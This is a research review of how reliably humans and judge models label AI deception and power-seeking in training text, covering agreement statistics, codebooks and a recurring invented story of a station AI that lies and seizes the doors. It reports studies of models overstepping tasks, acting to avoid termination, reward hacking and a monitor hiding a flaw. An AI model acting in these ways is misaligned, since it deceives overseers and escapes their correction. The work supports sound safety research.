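Constructed scenarios remove much of the guesswork. The researcher decides in advance what is true and what the AI knows, and often gives it a motive. The coder then gives a few paragraphs one label. The stories in Jang and Jung's study were much longer, at 316 to 1,201 sentences, and a literary author may deliberately leave a character's motives unclear or use an unreliable narrator.

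Agreement also depends on the instructions coders receive. Cai et al. and Casey et al. wrote definitions meant to lead every coder to the same answer. Jang and Jung told their coders to be consistent in their own labeling and to choose the closest label according to their own reading. They also didn't let coders discuss the stories or adjust their labels to match each other's. Low agreement was predictable under these instructions, and it doesn't show how well the same five people would have agreed if they had used a strict codebook.

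None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the rules and how much from the material. The best clue is the education scenarios, where kappa was about 0.3 lower than in the other scenarios even though the coders, definitions and model were the same. Written rules therefore don't guarantee high agreement when the text leaves the aim unclear. Among training documents, coders would probably agree more on a news report that spells out what an AI system did and why than on a novel. Agreement on the news report would probably be closer to that on the constructed scenarios.

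### Power-seeking

There is very little evidence on how well people agree about power-seeking, and even less on covert power-seeking. The closest study, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), put language models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance work. It defines power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the task needs. Concealment is one of the five kinds of behaviour it looks for, so open power-seeking also counts.

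A judge model flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers accepted 40 of these and rejected 11. These figures measure how often people agreed with the judge model, not how often two people would agree with each other. The flagged cases do suggest where people might differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, would finish its assigned task and start the next one in the queue without instructions, guessing from the task's name what to do. Azarm and colleagues judged some of the flagged behaviour to be this sort of confusion rather than a strategy, but a coder who read only the list of commands could reasonably have called it an unauthorised expansion of the model's role.

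Claude Opus 4.6 shows more clearly why coders need to judge concealment separately. The prompt sometimes included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed too few tests. Claude often went back to tasks it had failed and tried to fix them, stating openly that it was doing so to stay above the threshold. Azarm and colleagues treat this as a sign of self-preservation. A coder looking for covert power-seeking would have to reject it, because Claude did not conceal what it was doing.

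The hardest judgement is probably whether an AI gained more than its task required. Azarm and colleagues found that their judge models flagged too much, so they rewrote the prompts to make the judges ignore unneeded administrator privileges where using them was standard practice. There is no standard practice to appeal to for a fictional station computer like Warden.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, provides some indirect evidence on this judgement. Three coders read 156 scenarios and decided whether the agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Alpha was only 0.437 for the four options, and 0.543 for the simpler choice of whether to act. The coders agreed more on whether the agent should hold back than on why, which is consistent with the arithmetic for combined judgements. The evidence is indirect because they judged what an agent should do,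 rather than whether it had already exceeded its task.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.62 between human coders who judged whether a model had refused requests for help with gaining power. That figure measures agreement about refusal, so it isn't evidence about recognising power-seeking. A codebook could still use the paper's distinction between gaining power without taking it from anyone and gaining it at someone else's expense. An AI that copies itself to an unused server gains power in the first way, and Warden gained it in the second when it took control of the doors from the crew. Coders given only the phrase "gain in control" might disagree about the server case.

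### Is disagreement an error?

Cai and colleagues had two experts discuss all 86 cases, out of 1,200, in which their labels differed and settle on one reference label for each. Resolving disagreements makes sense because a filter has to keep or remove a document, and testing a judge model requires a reference answer. Many disagreements are also simple mistakes. A coder may miss a sentence or forget a rule, and will usually correct the label when a colleague points this out.

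Jang and Jung, by contrast, avoided a majority label because they thought it would dilute the individual readings they wanted to capture. They regard agreement of around 50% as a finding about literature. On their view, if three of five careful readers think Warden lied and two do not, the three-to-two split is the most accurate label for the story.

Settling disagreements through discussion and keeping every coder's label can both mislead. Once coders have settled a disagreement, the final label doesn't show whether the passage was a close call or an obvious lie. A judge model that sides with the expert who gave way then loses as many points as one that misses a blatant fabrication. Discussion can also produce agreement simply because one person is more senior or more stubborn. Keeping every label can preserve mistakes as though they were interpretations. The coder who marked 204 passages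 where the others marked about 50 may have had a richer reading of the story or may have misunderstood the task, and the count alone doesn't show which.

The choice between majority rule and counting each story in proportion to its votes also affects the statistics. Suppose three of five coders mark each of 100 stories as deceptive. Majority rule counts all 100 as deceptive, while proportional counting gives a total of 60. If only two of the five marked each story, the totals would be 0 under majority rule and 40 under proportional counting. The difference is small when most documents are clear, but it could be large for a rare label if coders disagree about many of the documents that any of them marks.

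Researchers who study training data also need the original labels to test whether a story that divides human readers affects a model differently from one in which the deception is obvious. The final label alone doesn't show which stories divided readers.

Teams should probably resolve some disagreements and record others, depending on the cause. If one coder missed Warden's last page, the team should correct the label. If the coders disagree about whether hiding a motive counts as concealment, the team should add a rule and recode the affected documents. If both have read the last page and applied the same rules but still differ over whether Warden knew that the airlock worked, more discussion is unlikely to produce a better answer, and the team should record the split. To tell these cases apart, coders need to make each of the three judgements separately and note the passage they relied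 on. That takes longer than ticking one box, and estimating the spread of judgements requires more than two coders per document, so most teams could do this only for the sample they use as reference labels.

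## How closely do judge models match human coders?

In recent tests on games and chatbot answers, the best judge models agreed with human coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other. But when four judge models labeled the same 600 answers with the same codebook, one found half as much deception as another, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The evidence on fiction is older and shows much lower agreement. None of these studies tested deception labels on training documents, but one measured agreement on narrative features of passages from a pretraining corpus.

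### Games and software tasks

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a judge model matched human coders, using a version of the game Among Us that they built in Minecraft. Language models play all eight characters, two of whom are secretly "imposters" who try to kill the others without being voted out by the group. Two of the researchers labelled the imposters' deceptive acts in 48 games and merged their notes into 23 categories, such as faking a task, inventing an alibi or fleeing after a kill. Kappa was 0.792 between the two coders and 0.709 between a coder and the judge model, Qwen3.6-27B.

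The two kappas aren't fully comparable. Ahn and colleagues report in their appendix that they had the second coder's labels for only 10 of the 48 games, so the kappas probably come from different sets of games. The coders also devised the categories while reading these games and dropped one that only one of them had used. That should have raised their agreement with each other, while the judge model had only the written definitions.

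As in other constructed scenarios, the judge model had little to infer from the game logs. It had access to the imposters' identities and to private notes in which an imposter stated its plan, such as faking a mission to avoid suspicion.

Four other models labelled the same 48 games, with kappas from 0.547 (GPT-4.1) to 0.677 (Kimi-K2.5). GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.609, but its F1 score was 0.771, almost the same as Qwen's 0.783. Kappa requires both labellers to place an act at the same step of the game, while F1 pairs each act with the nearest one of the same kind. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have found much the same acts but placed some at different steps. These differences in placement would hardly matter to someone labelling whole documents.

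All five judge models did worse when a different model controlled the games' characters. GPT-4.1-mini had controlled them in the first 48 games. In two further games, Qwen controlled them, and the judge models' kappas ranged from 0.315 to 0.661, while the human coders' agreement rose slightly, to a kappa of 0.827. Two games are a very small sample. Even so, a judge model's score on one kind of text may not hold for a pretraining corpus, which mixes text from millions of authors.

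The best judge model in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Kimi-K2.6, seems to have done about as well as the two researchers who labelled the same 100 responses. The researchers agreed with each other on 91. A third researcher settled the other nine, normally in favour of one of the first two, so each of them must have matched the final labels on about 95 or 96 responses on average. Kimi matched the final labels on 94, slightly below that average but above the 91. The researchers had an advantage, though, because their own labels helped to determine the final ones.

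The other two candidates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, matched 88 and 89 of the final labels. The researchers picked Kimi because it did best on these same 100 responses, so its score on new ones would probably be a little lower. For half the responses, the labeller had to decide whether a model knew a task was impossible and still presented it as achievable. The labeller could use the model's written reasoning to decide this, but web documents about AI rarely include anything similar.

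### Four judges with one codebook

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used GPT-5-Nano to decide whether models' answers were deceptive. To check its labels, they asked 22 students to label a sample of answers, then removed the unclear ones, which left 231. GPT-5-Nano flagged 88.9% of the answers that the students called deceptive, and the students agreed with 94.4% of its flags. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.916 for the deceptive class and 0.832 for the non-deceptive class.

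These figures imply that kappa was about 0.75 and that the students called roughly two thirds of the answers deceptive. Like kappa, an F1 score depends heavily on that share. GPT-5-Nano wrongly flagged about 11% of the non-deceptive answers. If its error rates stayed the same but only 2% of answers were deceptive, its F1 score for the deceptive class would drop from 0.916 to about 0.24.

The students and the judge model, GPT-5-Nano, had different instructions. Asad and colleagues told the students not to infer intent and to mark any answer that would leave a reader with a misleading impression. The judge's codebook required evidence that the answering model was trying to mislead someone. The labels still matched well, perhaps because the answers came with written reasoning that often made the intent clear. On web text, the two definitions could easily lead to different labels. A news report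 about a chatbot that repeats a popular misconception would count as showing deception under the students' definition but not under the judge's.

Asad and colleagues then gave GPT-5-Nano's codebook to three more judge models and had all four label 600 answers, about half of which GPT-5-Nano had flagged. Kappa was 0.80 between GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but only 0.39 between GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The published agreement figures imply that Claude flagged about 47% of the answers, Luna about 45% and Gemini only about 25%, so a team using Gemini instead of GPT-5-Nano would have reported about half as much deception in the same answers. Nearly all of the disagreement between GPT-5-Nano and Gemini concerned answers that GPT-5-Nano flagged and Gemini cleared. The codebook told the judges to clear an answer when the evidence was ambiguous, and Gemini may have required more evidence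 than GPT-5-Nano did.

Asad and colleagues warn that agreement between Luna and Claude doesn't show that their labels were right, since nobody has reference labels for these 600 answers. Disagreement does put a lower limit on error. GPT-5-Nano and Gemini gave different labels to 30.5% of the answers. If each answer has one correct label, at least one of the two models was wrong on each of those answers, so at least one of them mislabelled 15% or more of the full set. But two models can make the same mistakes, so even perfect agreement doesn't limit how often they are wrong. For example, if both excused an AI whenever the narrator forgave it, they would agree about Warden and both miss the lie. Models trained on much the same text could well share an error like that, and only comparison with human labels would expose it.

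### Unreliable narrators

Fiction adds a difficulty that game logs don't have, because the narrator may be wrong about the story. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can notice this. Its dataset, TUNA, contains 817 first-person texts of 24 to 1,050 tokens: 499 excerpts from fiction, 106 blog posts, 112 Reddit posts and 100 hotel reviews. Ten coders who had studied English literature at university labelled the texts, with at least two coders on each. Each coder spent about five minutes on a text, and the labelling took an estimated 172 hours in total. When two coders disagreed, they discussed the text and settled on one label.

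The coders looked for three signs that a narrator might be unreliable. The first was wording that suggests doubt, such as hedging, a defensive tone or an admission of poor memory. The second was a conflicting point of view, as in one example where the narrator is delighted with a business offer and then overhears a judge call the people behind it scammers. The third was whether the narrator fitted one of four familiar character types: the naïf, the madman, the rogue or the clown.

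| What the coders looked for | Possible labels | Kappa between coders | Best model's F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal cues | 2 | 0.75 | 63.9 |
| Conflicting point of view | 3 | 0.71 | 35.8 |
| Character type | 5 | 0.73 | 30.8 |

The experts agreed about equally well on all three, while the models' scores fell by half. Part of that fall comes from the number of labels. These F1 scores are averages over the labels, and random guessing would score at most about 50 with two labels, 33 with three and 20 with five. Compared with guessing, the models did worst on conflicting points of view, where the best model barely beat it. This is the most worrying of the three results for deception labels, because labeling a story like Warden's requires noticing when one character's account undermines another's.

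Brei and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. Llama, given one worked example, had the best scores for verbal cues and character types. A fine-tuned Phi-3-medium did best on conflicting points of view. The only reasoning model, o3-mini, never scored above 45 on verbal cues. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current judge model would do.

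TUNA also excludes narrators who lie on purpose, though they matter most for deception. Brei and colleagues follow the critic Wayne Booth, for whom an unreliable narrator is sincerely mistaken. The dataset can still test whether a model takes a narrator's account at face value. A judge model that did so might accept the engineer's forgiving view of Warden. The texts are also much shorter than most stories, and longer texts raise other problems.

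### Passages from a pretraining corpus

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) come closest to labelling training documents at scale. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, they measured how much the text in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, resembles storytelling. One of the researchers labelled 400 three-sentence passages, and two other people relabelled about 120 of them for most features. The coders scored nine features from 1 to 5 by how central each was to the passage. For pairs of events, they also recorded which happened first and whether one caused or enabled the other.

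The table shows how closely coders agreed with each other and how closely three language models agreed with the human labels. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, except in the last two rows, which show kappa.

| Feature | Between coders | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's perspective | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Emotions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
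| Thoughts and motives | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Change in a character's condition | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Concrete language | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Sense of time | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sense of place | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Sensory detail | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Order of two events | 0.65 | 0.56 | not tested | 0.54 |
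| Causal link between two events | 0.61 | 0.55 | not tested | 0.58 |

On the five features that concern characters, Claude and Gemma matched the human labels about as well as a second person did, and Qwen did somewhat worse. The models fell further below the agreement between human coders on the order of events, and slightly below it on causes. Small differences in the table mean little, because the models' figures for the first nine features come from 200 passages and the human coders' figures come from about 120.

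These results are only partly encouraging for deception labels. The feature nearest to knowledge and intent, "thoughts and motives", measures how prominent a character's thoughts are, not whether the character believed what it said, so a model could score it perfectly and still mistake a lie for an error. Labeling covert power-seeking often depends on a causal question, such as whether Warden took over the doors because of the fault or used the fault as a pretext.

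Deception labels also can't be made by averaging scores for short passages, which is how Johnson and colleagues score documents. Averaging makes sense for emotion, but in the Warden story a single passage on the last page decides the label, and the other passages would outweigh it in an average.

The study does show how a team could afford to label millions of documents. Gemma labelled 25,000 passages for the character and setting features and a separate 25,000 for the event features. Johnson and colleagues then trained two small classifiers, each with about 125 million parameters, to reproduce those labels, and ran them on 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. On passages that nobody had used to check the larger models, the classifiers' average alpha with the human labels was 0.68, slightly below the 0.71 for the three language models. However, the classifiers learned only from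 Gemma's labels, so if Gemma consistently mislabelled a certain kind of text, they could repeat the mistake across the whole collection, much as the simulated network did in Reidsma and Carletta's experiment.

### When a model uses its own definition

A judge model given a codebook may still apply a different definition of the category. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, a plain-language account of their research at Caltech, give the example of a player who tells another that they are awful at a game. The message might count as toxic under a codebook for gaming chat, because it insults someone and disrupts play, but it would not under one for hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. Training data contains many uses of the word "toxic", and the meaning the model learned may not match the codebook's.

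*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. With only the category's name in the prompt, the models' average accuracy was 80.3%. Adding the correct definition raised it to 82.0%. Across all the prompts tested, which also included worked examples, the models corrected only 34.8% of their initial errors, and 20.8% of those in which they had reported more than 90% confidence.

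The definitions affected how the models labeled comments. When the researchers swapped in a narrow definition of hate speech from another collection, the models flagged too few comments, by 12 percentage points, and with a broad definition of gaming toxicity they flagged too many, by 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% with every definition, so a team couldn't have used it to detect that the definition was wrong.

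Casanova and colleagues tested whether the models' own concepts of toxicity explained their errors. They prompted each model to describe toxicity in its own words and measured how similar its description was to each collection's definition. Models whose descriptions were closer tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the collections. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the mismatch caused the errors. The study also can't show whether these concepts came from pretraining or from later stages such as safety training.

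Deception seems open to the same problem. In the four-room game described earlier, Casey and colleagues counted some silences as deception. A model that equates deception with lying could miss those cases even when given that rule. For power-seeking, a model might flag a robot uprising but miss a station computer that takes over some doors. The Caltech study tested neither category, and most of its models date from 2023 and 2024. The four newer judges that Asad and colleagues compared still disagreed widely under one codebook, though either differences in strictness or differences in definition could explain that.

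Casanova and colleagues recommend checking how a model defines a concept before using the model to label at scale. For example, a team could ask the model what counts as deception by an AI and compare the answer with the codebook. Casanova and colleagues also suggest trying several wordings of the definition, because small changes can shift the labels.

One result complicates their explanation. On a collection of Fox News comments, the models' accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. The highest accuracy came from a definition written for Twitter, so the human coders may not have followed their own codebook very closely. If so, some of the models' persistent "errors" may have been correct.

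### When the human label is wrong

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes in four existing datasets in which people had labeled whether a piece of text was consistent with its source. In one example, people had wrongly labeled a reply "inconsistent" when both it and its source said that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee in 2016.

The researchers took 160 examples from each of four datasets and combined the answers of four language models. Where the models' answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers labelled the example again without seeing either, then discussed any differences. The models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the original labels, depending on the dataset, and the researchers concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong. Over all four datasets, these percentages work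 out to 182 disagreements, of which the researchers sided with the models in 84, so a little under half of the models' apparent errors were errors in the human labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, the researchers sided with them in over two thirds of disagreements.

This is a serious objection to treating human labels as the truth, but the method favours the models. The researchers rechecked only the examples on which the models and the original labels differed, so corrections could only raise the models' scores, which rose by as much as 15%. The researchers would not have found mistakes that a model and the original coder shared. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the examples on which the models and the original labels agreed.

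The question in those datasets was also easier to settle than most questions about deception, because anyone can compare a sentence with its source. There is no such source for whether Warden knew that the airlock worked, so rechecking would help less with labels that depend on what a character knew or wanted.

Disagreement among human coders limits how closely a model can match them. If five coders split three to two over a story, a judge model can agree with at most three of them. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared three models with individual coders on labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a coder was how much the coders disagreed among themselves. This mattered far more than the coders' gender, race or education, and also more than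 the choice of model or prompt. A judge model with a low kappa on a set of ambiguous novels may therefore be no worse than one with a high kappa on news reports. Reporting agreement separately for documents on which the coders were unanimous would show how often each model gets the clear cases wrong.

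## Does the text show AI misbehaviour or approve of it?

Two coders can agree on everything that happens in the Warden story and still give it opposite labels, without either misreading it. This happens when one coder records depiction (what the document shows an AI doing) and the other looks for endorsement (approval of what the AI does, from the author or through the overall framing). The first marks it as a story about a deceptive AI because Warden lied about the airlock. The second marks it as a favourable portrayal because the engineer who tells the story forgives Warden.

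Agreement can be low simply because one coder marks every document that shows deception and another marks only those that approve of it. Suppose 100 of 200 documents show an AI deceiving someone, and 15 of those 100 approve of the deception. The first coder marks 100 documents and the second marks 15. They agree on 115 of the 200 documents (57.5%), and kappa is only 0.15. Each coder has applied their own rule perfectly, so more careful reading would not raise agreement.

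### Whose approval counts?

A coder who knows that the question is about approval still has to decide whose approval to judge. The character Warden presumably thinks its lie was justified, and the engineer who narrates the story forgives it, but the story as a whole may convey something else. Critics use Wayne Booth's term "implied author" for the outlook a reader infers from the entire work, including how the plot turns out and what the narrator fails to notice. The real author may hold quite different views.

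Two possible endings show why the narrator is a poor guide. In one, the engineer writes that Warden only wanted to live, and the crew sits down to dinner. In the other, the engineer writes the same sentence while Warden quietly locks the cabin door from outside. The narrator's forgiveness is identical, but the second ending presents it as a terrible mistake. A coder who took the stance from the narrator would label both versions the same way. (A labeller also has to reach the ending, which is a separate problem with long documents.)

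Coders rarely know much about the real author, and two coders who know different amounts could disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. A codebook can reasonably include a rule to ignore the author's interviews and reputation. Satire is an exception, because the website's name may be the clearest sign that a piece is a joke.

Three more invented documents show how far depiction and endorsement can come apart:

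- A safety paper reports that a model hid a mistake from its overseers during a test, and recommends closer monitoring.
- A satirical press release thanks a company's chatbot for lying to customers, which spared them the stress of accurate bills.
- A manifesto argues that machines should rule because people have failed, and urges future AIs to take control before anyone notices.

| Document | Does an AI misbehave in it? | Stance of the work as a whole | Status |
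|---|---|---|---|
| Warden story | Yes | Depends on the ending | Fiction |
| Safety paper | Yes | Disapproves | Fact |
| Satire | Yes | Disapproves, though every sentence is praise | Fiction |
| Manifesto | No | Approves | Opinion |

The satire is the most likely to fool a literal reader. In the study of unreliable narrators, the older models were poor at noticing conflicting points of view. The manifesto causes a different problem because no AI does anything in it. If coders were asked about approval only after they had found misbehaviour, they would miss the only one of the four documents that clearly approves of it.

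### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole claims. The manifesto uses the claim that people are unfit to govern, while a critic who quotes the manifesto to attack it only mentions the claim.

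The distinction between use and mention differs somewhat from the one between endorsement and depiction. The Warden story, for example, depicts a lie without quoting anyone's opinion about lying. But a labeller can get either distinction wrong in the same way, by reacting to alarming words and overlooking what the writer is doing with them.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech or misinformation and often repeat parts of it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate speech and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. The researchers then used GPT-4 to classify whether the replies were hateful or misinformation. It wrongly labelled 15.78% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.54% of the others. The first mistake may have caused the second, but a confusing reply could also have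 caused both.

Prompts that taught GPT-4 to distinguish use from mention led to much less false flagging. The best one defined the two terms, gave worked examples and told the model to reason step by step. It cut the share of replies wrongly flagged as hateful from 8.89% to 1.55%, and as misinformation from 10.21% to 4.18%. But it also slightly reduced detection of actual hate speech, from 80.00% to 77.61%, and of actual misinformation, from 91.98% to 89.57%.

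GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors may be more useful. GPT-4 did better when a reply used blunt words such as "fake" or "lying", and worse when the disagreement was subtle. It also wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.84% of those without. Novelists seldom state their disapproval of a character outright, and novels are full of quotation marks. If newer judge models still have any of these weaknesses, they would cause the most errors in fiction.

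*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a newer test of this distinction that is harder to pass by luck. It includes 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Roman letters. The sentences in each pair share most of their words but have opposite labels, and a classifier passes the pair only if it labels both correctly. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence contains a slur against a woman and the other condemns calling a woman by that slur. On these, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but passed only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly, but this is probably a best case, because the model had already seen how the test was designed and the sentences came from only 40 templates.

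One of their examples exposes a gap in the scheme. The sentence "She was called [slur]" is labelled "misogynistic", although it only reports an insult and so mentions the slur rather than using it. The language model marked two templates of this kind as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. The test therefore partly measures whether the speaker objects to the word, not just whether the speaker uses it. Text about AI must contain many similar sentences, such as a news item that reports a chatbot's lie to a customer without comment. A stance label therefore needs a neutral option, and the codebook has to specify that reporting a lie without criticising it doesn't count as approval.

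The paired design would work well for testing AI labels. A team could write each test story twice, changing only the framing, and check that the judge model's label for the AI's behaviour stays the same while its label for the story's stance changes. The two endings of the Warden story make such a pair if coders ignore the locked cabin door when they record the original lie.

### How existing rules handle stories

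*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that tests whether chatbots give hazardous answers. Under its rules for coders, most labels depend partly on whether an answer approves of the behaviour. An answer may describe violent crime, for example, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. A separate rule lets fictional characters say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice. A chatbot should not encourage anyone to rob a bank, but it may write a scene in which one robber urges another to go through with a heist. Hateful views are also acceptable in educational or documentary contexts. The rules are stricter for child sexual exploitation, where describing the abuse is enough to make an answer unacceptable.

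These rules make sense for judging a chatbot, where the concern is what an answer might lead a user to do, but they would work badly for counting portrayals of AI. A codebook with similar rules would flag the manifesto but not the safety paper, the satire or, probably, the Warden story. Researchers counting how often training documents show a deceptive AI would then miss these examples.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives the opposite rule in its instructions for a judge model, which filtered synthetic documents about ChatGPT by comparing each one with a constitution for ChatGPT. The judge must fail any document in which ChatGPT acts against the constitution, even if the writer calls the behaviour a failure or misalignment. Documents may criticise ChatGPT, describe a hypothetical violation, include a user's request for one, or state what ChatGPT should avoid. If extended to AI in general,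 this rule would reject the safety paper and might well let the manifesto through, since no AI acts in the manifesto.

So two reasonable sets of rules would sort the same documents in nearly opposite ways. Each set suits its purpose, and neither team needed to know both what an AI did and what the writer thought of it.

*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to keeping the voices apart. It labels Reddit stories on ten dimensions, including why the author told the story, how readers would judge the characters, what moral they would draw and whether they would support the opinion it implies. The most common reason for telling a story, at 40%, was to justify or challenge a belief. The stance label records the reader's stance, so it can change with the audience even if the text stays the same. For example, a community of AI enthusiasts might support a manifesto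 that most people would oppose. A codebook for endorsement needs to label the stance of the work instead.

A language model first writes a sentence predicting how readers in that community would respond, and a classifier then turns the sentence into labels. To measure agreement, two coders labelled 50 of these sentences for each dimension. Mire and colleagues report the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder picks "entertain" and "show identity" and the other picks only "entertain", the index is 0.5. The average was 0.732, and the lowest for any dimension was about 0.52.

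Those figures are less informative about stories than they look, because they are not corrected for chance and the coders were labelling one-line predictions, not stories. Under the coding guide, coders judge stance by the keywords at the start of the sentence, such as "support" or "counter". This also explains why the classifier has an F1 score of 1.00 on stance. It scored 0.65 on morals, where the sentence does not reveal the answer.

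The harder step is going from the story to a sentence that states a predicted response. Mire and colleagues checked this step by asking members of the public whether the predicted responses were plausible, and at least 94% of the ratings were positive. But incompatible responses can all be plausible. A reader could accept both that people would forgive Warden and that they would be horrified by it, so high plausibility doesn't mean that coders starting from the story would have chosen the same response.

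Under their guide, coders choose a story's moral by its theme, even when the text does not fully endorse the value concerned. A codebook for AI labels could usefully adopt a similar rule for behaviour, with coders recording deception whatever the author's attitude to it.

### One label or separate fields?

A single label such as "approving portrayal of AI misbehaviour" takes little work, because coders make only one decision for each document, and it is enough for a yes-or-no filter. But the safety paper and a recipe both get a "no", so if the team later has a question that depends on the difference, someone has to read the documents again.

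A team can instead use separate fields for what the AI does, the work's stance, and whether the AI's actions are factual, fictional or hypothetical. It can combine these fields into a single label afterwards. Separate fields also make disagreements easier to diagnose. The two coders who gave Warden opposite labels would match on behaviour and differ only on stance, so the team would know which part of the codebook to fix.

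Separate fields take longer to fill in, and labellers disagree about each one. They also divide an already rare category into smaller ones. If 2% of documents show AI deception and 5% of those approve of it, only one document in 1,000 does both. Labellers would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen documents to find one example for testing the judge model.

The factual or fictional field is hard to code consistently when a document's status differs from that of the events it describes. A newspaper article may summarise the plot of a film, and a safety paper may include an invented scenario. Coders should probably record the status of the AI's actions, not that of the document, so that a film robot's murders are coded as fictional even in a newspaper. Without this rule, some coders will label the document and others the actions. Forecasts written as stories would still be hard to classify,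 which is one reason to have a "hypothetical" option.

A reasonable compromise is to record behaviour for every document, but stance and status only for documents that show or discuss AI deception or power-seeking. Limiting the rule to documents that show these behaviours would leave out the manifesto. Labellers then do the extra work on only a small part of the corpus, and teams that only want a broad filter can skip stance and status.

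### Which field matters for training?

If the labels are meant to predict how documents affect a model, the team should care most about the field that best captures what the model learns from them. The argument for behaviour is that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and an indignant report about a lying chatbot still describes a chatbot lying. The model may learn something about journalists from the indignation, but on this view, many condemnations of deceptive AI would still teach it that AIs deceive. Tice and colleagues sorted their synthetic documents this way, by the action the AI took, whether the document was a research paper or a film summary.

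*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* gives some evidence that a document's claims about an AI's conduct affect models trained on it, beyond the effect of its vocabulary. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on synthetic documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it, and both sets used the related keywords about equally often. In one of the most capable models tested, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the "prone" documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the "never" documents. The effects became much weaker after realistic post-training, and the most harmful ones largely disappeared.

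In the same model, though, the "never" documents also raised the share of responses with reasoning about how to get reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% for the "prone" documents. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the "never" documents discussed maximising reward to explain that following the user's intent was the best way to do it. A document can apparently teach a model to reason about reward even when it describes an AI that behaves well. That gives some reason to worry about documents that condemn misbehaviour in detail, but the experiment varied what the documents said Claude does, not whether the writer objected to misbehaviour.

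*Story Imprinting* also provides evidence that framing matters. In one experiment, each story showed a human helper either assisting someone with a spreadsheet or comforting someone in difficulty. The helper was always useful, and only the narrator's description of the helper's manner indicated whether they enjoyed the task. For example, the helper's fingers might find the keyboard at once or pause mid-keystroke. When asked to choose between spreadsheet work and comforting someone, the trained models chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which helpers seemed to like them, 16% after stories in which helpers seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral ones. A label based only on what the helper said and did would have missed the difference that produced this result.

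However, the narration in those stories conveyed the character's attitude, not a verdict on the character. If the result carries over to misbehaviour, whether Warden lies with shame or with satisfaction might matter more than whether the engineer forgives it afterwards. Who holds an opinion seems to matter too. In another experiment, characters argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today, and small details such as a sweatshirt linked them to a university. The trained model favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers when the characters from elite universities argued for that side, but in only 21.1% when they argued for people alive today. A single field for the whole work's stance could not capture this, because it doesn't record which character approves.

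Documents that condemn AI misbehaviour might even be useful for training. OpenAI found that training on documents about misaligned AIs sometimes led to better behaviour than training on documents about aligned ones. Its published example from the misaligned set is an invented news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. The feature also discusses what the case implies for future safety design, so a coder would record misbehaviour but no approval. OpenAI tentatively suggests that making failures more prominent helps the model learn good behaviour faster in later reinforcement learning. It adds that undesirable training data may be especially useful when the surrounding text puts it in context. If that is correct, a filter that removes every depiction of misbehaviour would also remove some helpful text.

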